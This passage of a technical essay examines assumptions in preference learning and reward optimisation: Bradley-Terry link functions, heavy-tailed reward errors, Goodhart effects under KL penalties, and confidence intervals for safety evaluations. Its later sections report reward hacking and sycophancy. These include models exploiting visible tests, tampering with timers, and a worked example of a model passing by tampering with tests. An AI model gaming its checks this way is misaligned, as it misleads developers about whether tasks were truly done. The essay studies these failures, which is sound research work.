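A heavier tail makes the problem worse, because a 99% win rate implies a much larger score gap under Cauchy noise than under lighter-tailed noise. When judges are unanimous, any curve that reaches 100% only at an infinite gap will fit an infinite gap, so the remedy is to bound the score rather than to choose a different tail.

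Developers can lower β to make IPO respond more strongly, but the bound still keeps the last three rows almost the same, at 134, 147 and 148 to 1 when β = 0.1. This similarity is desirable if the rare dissenting votes are mistakes, but if they carry information about how much worse B is, IPO discards most of it.

IPO also doesn't keep the whole model close to the original. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution if the comparisons cover every answer the original model might give, and show that it can have infinitely many if they don't. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on a public set of dialogue preferences, then tested them on unrelated commonsense and mathematics questions. Both DPO and IPO significantly reduced performance, while the paper's own method, which adds a separate KL term, did not.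 Since IPO has no logistic tail, the more likely cause is that nothing in the preference data restrained the model on unrelated questions.

### How far can one strong preference move another?

Near-unanimous preferences also make predictions about other pairs unstable. Suppose answer A beats answer M 99% of the time, M beats answer B 1% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and predicts that A and B are evenly matched. If A's win rate against M is 99.9% instead, the predicted chance that A beats B rises to 91%. A hundred comparisons of A with M could not reliably distinguish the two win rates, because an answer with a 99% win rate wins all hundred about 37% of the time.

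*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit. The theorem covers every smooth, symmetric, increasing link function that approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, including the logistic. The heavier tail is again the less stable choice. In the example above, the same change moves the prediction from 50% to 78% under the normal curve and to 99.9% under the Cauchy.

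Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether trained language models behave this way. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples that compared them. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, and included no examples that compared the first with the third. The model's preference between the first and third sometimes swung from near 0 to near 1 after a comparatively small change in the data. However, the theory did not predict where some of these swings happened, which they tentatively attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation.

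The paper describes a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. It suggests accepting some instability in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening strong preferences in a general-purpose model. Another option is to ask people to rank three or more answers at once. The paper finds that this makes predictions less sensitive, but the data cost more to collect.

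### Does the learned reward reflect average human values?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of users vote against it. The Bradley-Terry model treats this real difference between users as noise, so it scores mentioning the grant 1.4 lower than the alternative, the same score it would give if every user mildly disliked the information and sometimes clicked at random.

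If low-income students gained only 2 units, the votes would be the same but the average value would be −0.4. No algorithm could use those votes to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the order of answers by average value when something unrecorded affects people's choices.

Preference training instead recovers the order by Borda count, the average win rate from the previous section. That order doesn't depend on the logistic noise model being right. But each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, so an answer that is vital to a few people can lose to one that is slightly more convenient for most.

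Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order of answers matches their order by average value if the variation around each answer's average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. That distribution need not be normal or logistic. The Pell Grant example violates the condition because users disagree far more about the grant than about other content, so the learned order can differ from the order by average value.

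In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can reduce average value. In their model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a user picks one answer over another is the logistic function of k times the difference between the two answers' values. At k = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. This randomness helps, because people with weak preferences choose their less preferred answer more often than people with strong preferences do, so the votes carry some information about how strong the preferences are.

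The distortion of a training method is the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2, or 2.5 at k = 5. Standard preference training has a distortion of at least roughly k when k is large, even without a KL limit. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k, and it has no upper bound if pairs are sampled in a way that makes some answers tend to appear together. These are worst cases, so a real population may lose much less.

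This result does depend on the shape of the curve. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its advantage in value, averaging the votes would average the values, and the resulting order would be correct. Gölz and colleagues attribute the unavoidable loss to the logistic curve's departure from linearity. The normal and Cauchy curves also flatten out, so using either one instead would not remove the loss.

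Siththaranjan and colleagues found a safety problem when they trained reward models on real preference data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

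They also trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of that distribution cut the combined figure to 20.3% when they assumed the distribution was normal, and to 13.4% when they let it take any shape over a fixed set of scores. The free-form version was slightly worse than the ordinary reward model at recognising helpful answers, with 66.2% accuracy against 68.2%. Part of the benefit may come from dropping the normal assumption, but most of it comes from representing the disagreement and then judging answers cautiously, by their low scores. Without that caution, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model.

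Using the average could also be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because giving extreme preferences their full weight would let a small group with very strong views control the result. Borda count limits that influence and is a defensible voting rule, but developers who adopt it by default have made a political choice without noticing.

### Does bias in the data predict bias in the reward?

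In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study whether annotators' preferences explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false beliefs. They pair every answer that agrees with the user with every answer that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average equals the reward model's average score for agreeing answers minus its average score for correcting answers. An auditor could then predict a reward model's bias without training it.

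The counterexample has four possible answers to one prompt. Answers a and b agree with the user and make up 10% and 50% of the original model's output. Answers c and d correct the user and make up 30% and 10%. The table shows how often annotators prefer each agreeing answer to each correction.

| | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|
| a wins | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b wins | 35.6% | 98.0% |

When the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answers scored 0.066 lower on average than the corrections, even though the measured bias of +0.316 suggests that the reward will favour agreement. All of the positive bias comes from the contest between b and d, which b wins 98% of the time, giving log-odds of 3.9. The fitted model can't reproduce that win rate, and its scores imply one of only 58%.

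Annotators prefer b to d, d to c (94.4% of the time) and c to b. No single set of scores can represent this cycle under any increasing curve, so the logistic curve is not the cause of the error. The measured bias is still positive with the normal curve. A plain average of win rates correctly gives a negative bias in this case, since agreeing answers win only 48% of the mixed comparisons.

The choice of curve can matter even without a cycle. Suppose every correction has a score of zero, 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average score is −0.024 under the logistic, which gives the rare bad answers very low scores, and +0.023 under the normal. The example is chosen to put these averages near zero, but it would be hard to tell from data which curve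 is right. The logistic predicts that a typical agreeing answer beats a bad one 98.7% of the time and the normal predicts 98.9%, a difference that would take about 6,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

Shapira and colleagues give a condition under which the measured bias still has the right sign. Suppose all the win rates between the groups, both actual and fitted, lie between δ and 1−δ, and the fitted rates differ from the actual ones by ε on average. If the measured bias exceeds ε/(δ(1−δ)), the true bias is also positive. With an average error of one percentage point, the measured bias must exceed 0.06 if win rates stay between 20% and 80%, but 0.51 if they range from 2% to 98%. An auditor therefore needs to report how well the model fits, particularly when some preferences are strong.

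The paper's experiments test a later step, how the reward affects the model's behaviour. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the claim that a biased reward produces biased behaviour, but not the claim that a bias measured in annotators' votes predicts the reward. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of answer, so some of the difference in scores may reflect style.

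### Do people's choices reveal their goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what people want from what they do. It often assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small, carefully constructed bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Rare choices illustrate this sensitivity. Someone who picks an option once in a thousand times behaves almost identically to someone who picks it once in a million, but the inferred gap in value is 6.9 for the first person and 13.8 for the second. Hong and colleagues also found that, under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error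 in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so better models of people would lead to better inferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their analysis includes wrong assumptions about parameters such as the discount rate, which is how much less people value later rewards. Suppose a person would value a reward at 15 today but discounts it by 40% because it is a year away. They will usually take 10 now instead. An observer who assumes a 10% discount will conclude that the person would value the later reward at less than about 11 today.

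More data would make that observer more confident in the wrong answer, and assuming heavier-tailed noise would not help, because the errors are always in the same direction. The same problem arises when annotators overrate confident or flattering answers. The learned ranking can still be correct under independent, identically distributed noise of any shape, but not under systematic errors like these.

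### Can training avoid the link function?

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) introduces a method that works even when the link function, the curve relating score gaps to win rates, is unknown. The method makes a small random change to the model's parameters, and a judge compares outputs from the old and new versions. If the new version wins most comparisons, the method takes a step in the direction of the change, and otherwise it steps the opposite way. Because it uses only which version won more often, it never converts a win rate into a score gap. The convergence proof assumes that the link function is increasing, symmetric and smooth, but does not assume a particular function.

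They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a simulated judge that followed either a logistic or a straight-line link. The other methods in the table assume the logistic link. ZPG, the researchers' earlier method, uses that link to estimate how large each improvement is. The numbers are average final rewards.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
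|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong curve, ZPG lost 22% of its reward on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. But the choice of method mattered more than the curve, since ZPG with the wrong curve still far outperformed DPO with the right one. A straight-line link is also a mild test because it has no tail, so the experiments provide little evidence about a judge who makes occasional mistakes however large the gap between the options, as a heavy-tailed curve would imply.

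Sign-SZPO still assumes that every outcome has one true value. It can also go wrong when a change helps a little in most cases and hurts a lot in the rest. Suppose a new version of a model improves 80% of answers by 1 unit and makes the other 20% worse by 20 units. A judge who reliably picks the better answer in each pair will favour the new version in 80% of comparisons, although it is worse on average. Zhang and Ying's theory addresses this by having the judge compare the average quality of large batches, but they admit that people may not be able to average many outcomes accurately.

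IPO also avoids the link function, and it can handle cycles because it uses win rates directly, without needing a single set of scores that explains them. However, the win rate it maximises is a Borda count whenever the comparison answers are equally common, so it would still drop the Pell Grant information. The objective in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) rewards a model for beating comparison answers drawn from a chosen distribution, and changing that distribution can change which answer has the highest win rate.

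Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture within the same KL limit can beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about k/2 however the comparison pairs are sampled, and that this is the best guarantee possible from one comparison per user. It would still favor the answer preferred by the 80% of students who don't want to read about the grant, because a vote between two options records only which one each student prefers.

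Recovering the average requires different data. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons from the same person would show how strong that person's preferences are, if their choices follow the logistic model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to numerical ratings of value, instead of comparisons, converges to the average even when unrecorded differences affect the ratings. But this works only if people use the scale in the same way, and one annotator may give a 7 out of 10 to a response that another values equally but rates a 9.

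## Does optimising a flawed reward fail only when its errors are heavy-tailed?

Training against a reward model's score favours the answers that the model overrates, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Theorems by Kwa and colleagues, introduced in the first section, relate the damage to how heavy-tailed the errors are. The mathematics is largely sound, but the result that true value keeps rising when errors are light-tailed assumes that the errors are independent of true value. Real reward models violate that assumption, and optimisation can then fail even if every error is normally distributed.

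### What selection gains when errors are independent

In the proxy reward U = V + X from earlier, suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. Among answers that score u, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to exp(−v²/2a) · exp(−(u−v)²/2b). Completing the square shows that this is a normal curve centred on u·a/(a+b), so the average true value is a fraction a/(a+b) of the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this identity and calls the shortfall regressional Goodhart. Selecting harder for high scores therefore raises the true value on average, but by less than it raises the score.

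The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n−1)/n, or 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages 3.85. If V and X both have variance 1, U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 5.4. On average, half of that comes from V, so the winner's true value is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

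If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers scores about 17.5 on average, but its true value averages only about 0.28. That is worse than choosing the higher-scoring of just two answers, which gives an average true value of 0.44.

An exponential tail lies between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponential error. Beyond a certain score, the expected true value stops changing. An exponential tail has the same shape beyond any point, so a higher score gives no more information about the true value. The logistic distribution has the same kind of tail, so a light-tailed error can also stop further optimisation from helping.

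*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcomes of best-of-n sampling when the true value is bounded. The first three rows of the table apply when errors are independent.

| Error | True value of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace or logistic | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student t, log-normal or power law | Eventually returns to the average |
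| Normal, with a spread that depends on true value | Approaches the value at which errors are most spread out, even if it is below average |

A heavy tail may do no harm at the sample sizes people use. In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that the chosen answer clearly got worse when errors followed a Student t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is still heavy-tailed by definition, but the chosen answer was still improving at n = 512. The tail's effect would appear only with far more samples.

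El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a different measure, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring answers. When the correlation over all answers is 0.99, they suggest that selecting fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the true value. If the error and true value are both normal, the limit under their rule of thumb is about the top two in 100 billion at the same overall correlation. Even in the normal case, the correlation among the selected answers approaches zero as selection tightens, but the expected true value keeps rising, so a falling correlation alone is not evidence of harm.

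### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

Most developers train the model rather than sample thousands of answers each time, and rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that a heavy tail leaves a loophole in this penalty. Choose a high threshold t, and let q(t) be the original model's chance of giving an answer that scores above it. Then raise the total probability of those answers to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. Each scores at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The KL cost is at most about

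(c/t) · ln(1/q(t)).

If the tail is heavy, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail the penalty approaches a constant, and for a normal tail it grows.

If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the smallest KL divergence from the original model that raises the mean by 10 is 10²/2, or 50 nats, achieved by shifting the whole curve. Suppose instead that the chance of exceeding x is x⁻³, starting from x = 1, which gives a similar standard deviation of about 0.87. The original model then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 to the mean, with a KL divergence of at most 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.16 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with only 0.0003 nats.

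These calculations change a distribution of scores directly, whereas training changes a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues prove that the loophole still exists in that case, because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a suitable choice of probabilities at each step can produce any distribution over finished texts. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, there are models with enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, which overstates the result, since average quality only returns to the original model's level.

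The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the example above, a developer would need about a billion samples to see one answer that scores over 1,000. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase the reward and the divergence together. They think the bad outcome is more likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed level. Under such a cap, once the reward is very large, a model can gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

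With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average score. If the error X is also independent of the true value V, optimisation raises true value by exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward. As in the previous section, the best trade-off under a penalty of strength β weights each answer by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and under independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. If V is standard normal, its mean becomes 1/β, which grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

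Kwa and colleagues state this guarantee for all light-tailed errors, but it can fail when the tail is exponential. If the error X is standard logistic, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less. The trade-off between reward and penalty then has no best policy, and the highest expected true value the argument can guarantee is 1. A normal error avoids this problem because its tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

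### What measurements of reward models found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. A Hill plot shows how the estimated tail index changes with the number of extreme values used to estimate it, and the estimate should level off if the tail follows a power law. It did not level off for Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal curve and one outlier, but random text is a poor stand-in for what a chatbot writes.

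Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never have written it. Using it for 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02. Best-of-10,000 sampling requires only 8.2 nats, so the sequence was an inefficient way to raise the score. A stronger search might still find something better, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

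These measurements are of the score U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed score only if the rest of the score were also heavy-tailed and cancelled it out.

More recent studies use newer reward models but do not establish what kind of tail their scores have. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models, including four from the Skywork V2 series, to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The paper reports that standard extreme-value distributions fit the scores reasonably well on one subset. But those distributions include light-tailed, power-law and bounded types, so the fit alone is not evidence for light tails.

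Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) applied a version of the Hill estimator to the rewards for 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found both "light" and "heavy" tails. They first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. No bounded score is heavy-tailed under the usual definition, so their result does not contradict the 2024 finding, though it shows that score distributions differ widely between prompts.

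### Why did over-optimisation appear anyway?

Two years before those measurements, Gao and colleagues had already seen true value fall as training continued. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

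Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which peaks at d = α/2β, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the penalty strength. Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n sampling, so their gold scores declined more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at the same divergence, and acted much like stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model.

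Independent normal errors cannot produce this fall because, by the identity above, true value rises steadily with the score. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion. Gui and colleagues have since proved, more generally, that best-of-n sampling never gets worse as n grows if errors are independent of true value and follow a normal, Laplace or logistic distribution. A fall therefore requires either errors with heavier tails than these or errors that depend on true value.

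Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the failure to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest from the theory that the features that produce large errors also make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the public ones they measured. The published experiments do not rule this out, but dependence between the proxy's errors and answer quality is the simpler explanation because it does not require the two sets of reward models to have different kinds of error.

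### Normal errors that depend on true value

Dependence between true value and error can make optimisation harmful even when both are normal, and so light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected true value at a high score u is then about u(a+c)/(a+b+2c), which matches the earlier formula when c is zero. They assume that the true value has the larger variance, which keeps this expectation positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point.

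Such a reward would be misleading from the start, so developers would probably notice. A jointly normal model also gives a straight line, which cannot rise and then fall. A score that is informative for typical answers but misleading for extreme ones is more troubling.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value. The true value is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Compared with a reward that has the same error on every answer, removing the error from the best and worst answers lowers the expected true value at a score of 20 from 4 to about 0.8. Almost every answer with that score is a mediocre one with a huge error, because an answer with no error would need a true value of 20 to reach it.

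The expected true value in this example approaches 1 as the score rises, not 0 as they state. Among the mediocre answers, those with values near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, and at extreme scores this difference determines which answers are selected. The example still shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough, because the benefit of optimisation is limited in a way it would not be if the errors were independent. Optimisation has no benefit at all only if the error varies most among average or poor answers, as in the last row of the table above. If the error varies most among the worst answers, strong selection chooses the worst answers.

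Mathematics problems and programming tasks make this easier to study because an answer is simply right or wrong. Yano and colleagues model the scores of right and wrong answers as two normal curves. If right answers have the higher mean, selecting between a few samples helps. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their best scores eventually overtake those of right answers. The crossover comes at roughly

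n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.1 it is far beyond any possible sample. A modest difference in spread thus decides whether the problem ever appears in practice.

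In their data, right answers had higher average scores, while wrong answers often had larger variance. This combination produces a rise followed by a fall, and they observed such falls in some settings. They also propose a rule that fits two normal curves to the scores and stops sampling near the estimated crossover. The rule helped on problems where extra sampling did harm, though it relies on a guess about which curve belongs to the right answers.

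Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with up to 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all on a set of short programming problems called MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set did. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked when it chose between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. With Starling-7B, choosing from 32 was 16.5 points less accurate than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues had found mostly light-tailed scores from a Starling reward model of the same size.

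The shape of the scores also did little to identify where a limit on n would help. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the spread of the top scores got 0.355, the share of top-scoring answers that were correct got 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy got 0.972. The last two require correct labels, which the shape of the scores can't replace. The test covered only 32 answers per prompt, so a reward model that passed could still fail with more.

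*HARVE* (2026) provides further evidence that errors follow patterns. It tests eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but the results varied sharply with the type of exploit. When the altered answer removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A language model can learn to trigger an error like this repeatedly, which it could not do with random noise.

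### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many developers now train models on tasks that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Such a reward cannot be heavy-tailed. If true value also lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1 in size, so it cannot be heavy-tailed either. Yet reward hacking still occurs, meaning that a model gets a high reward without doing what the developer intended.

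*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, describes reports by the evaluation group METR of leading models exploiting visible tests, reusing cached answers and tampering with the timer that measured their performance. It also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model trained with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive, since it covers only one family of models and the two models may differ in other ways.

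Optimising a flawed reward can fail even when the reward is bounded. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes by tampering with the tests once in 1,000. Training that makes it pass every time, while keeping the two methods in their original proportions, produces tampering in 91% of attempts. The trained model's KL divergence from the original is 6.8 nats, less than that of best-of-10,000 sampling.

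Honest solutions also become more common in this example, rising from 0.01% to 9%, so whether the trained model is better depends on how bad tampering is compared with an honest failure. If a failed attempt is useless but a hidden fake solution causes harm, the average true value can fall a long way. This can happen even though the size of the error is limited, because the harm to the user has no limit unless true value is bounded.

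For the same reason, clipping a reward to a fixed range only partly solves the problem. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they illustrate its limits with an AI that trades shares. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so an AI with a clipped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Can a different penalty help?

One alternative to KL is the chi-squared divergence, Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1, where Q is the original distribution and P is the new one. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily than KL does. In the power-law example, raising a one-in-a-billion chance to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.16 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

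The advantage comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average size of the error under the new model to √(1+χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the original model. If χ² is at most 1, for example, that factor is at most about 1.4. The bound doesn't require light tails or independence, but it does require the error to have finite variance, so it gives no protection against a power-law error with an index of 2 or below. It also doesn't help if the reward was already badly wrong on ordinary answers.

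The same property also restricts useful changes. Suppose the original model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and training raises this to half of all attempts. The KL divergence is about 6 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. A strict limit on chi-squared divergence would keep the model from learning to give that answer reliably.

Hsu and colleagues found this trade-off in tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Under a KL penalty, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, while under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. As the number of samples rose to 1,024, best-of-n sampling and its KL-based version typically began to lose accuracy. The chi-squared version avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Their own method estimates the tail of each prompt's scores to choose a penalty between the two, and it usually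 did better than either. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be wrong when the distribution of scores has several peaks.

### How much optimisation can preference data support?

The theory also affects how far developers should train on a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true values of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain in true value is at most

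σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1+2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At 8.2 nats and with ample data, the limit is 4.05σ, and best-of-10,000 sampling with a perfect reward achieves 3.85σ. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors.

The proof uses normality to calculate the average of e^(tV), where V is the true value and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, this average is finite and easy to calculate. For a heavy-tailed true value, it is infinite, and the proof gives no bound. The predicted growth with data also depends on the tail. The largest of M draws grows roughly as √(ln M) for a normal distribution, as ln M for an exponential one, and as M^(1/a) for a power law with index a.

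To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could produce. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, ln M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) had a small but statistically significant advantage.

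These results are evidence against very heavy tails with indices of 2 or 1, which would give growth proportional to √M or M respectively. They barely distinguish a normal tail from an exponential one, and they do not test a milder power law, such as one with growth proportional to M^(1/5). The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiments provide little evidence about the tail of the value that people place on answers.

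## Are the error bars on safety evaluations right?

When evaluators put error bars on a test score, they usually report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a pass-or-fail test in which a share p of n answers fail, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the resulting interval is called the Wald interval. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

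A 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 95% of the time if there are enough data, the questions are independent, and the scores have finite variance. Pass-or-fail scores are bounded, so they can't have heavy tails, but the interval for a failure rate can still be wrong if the sample is small, the rate is near 0 or 1, or some questions are related. Heavy tails can be a problem for measures with no upper limit, such as cost, completion time or damage.

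### Rates near zero

Suppose a model passes all 100 trials of a safety test. The observed failure rate is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0, as if failure were impossible.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval contains every failure rate at which a result at least this extreme would have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent trials is (1−p)^100. This falls to 2.5% when p is 3.6%, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. Evaluators who want only an upper limit can use 5% instead of 2.5%, which gives 3.0%. The "rule of three" generalizes this to a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

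The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. At a candidate rate of 3%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points even if nobody has seen a failure. The interval contains every candidate rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using that candidate's standard error. This change alone fixes the [0, 0] result, so the Wald interval's main fault is its estimate of the standard error, not the bell curve.

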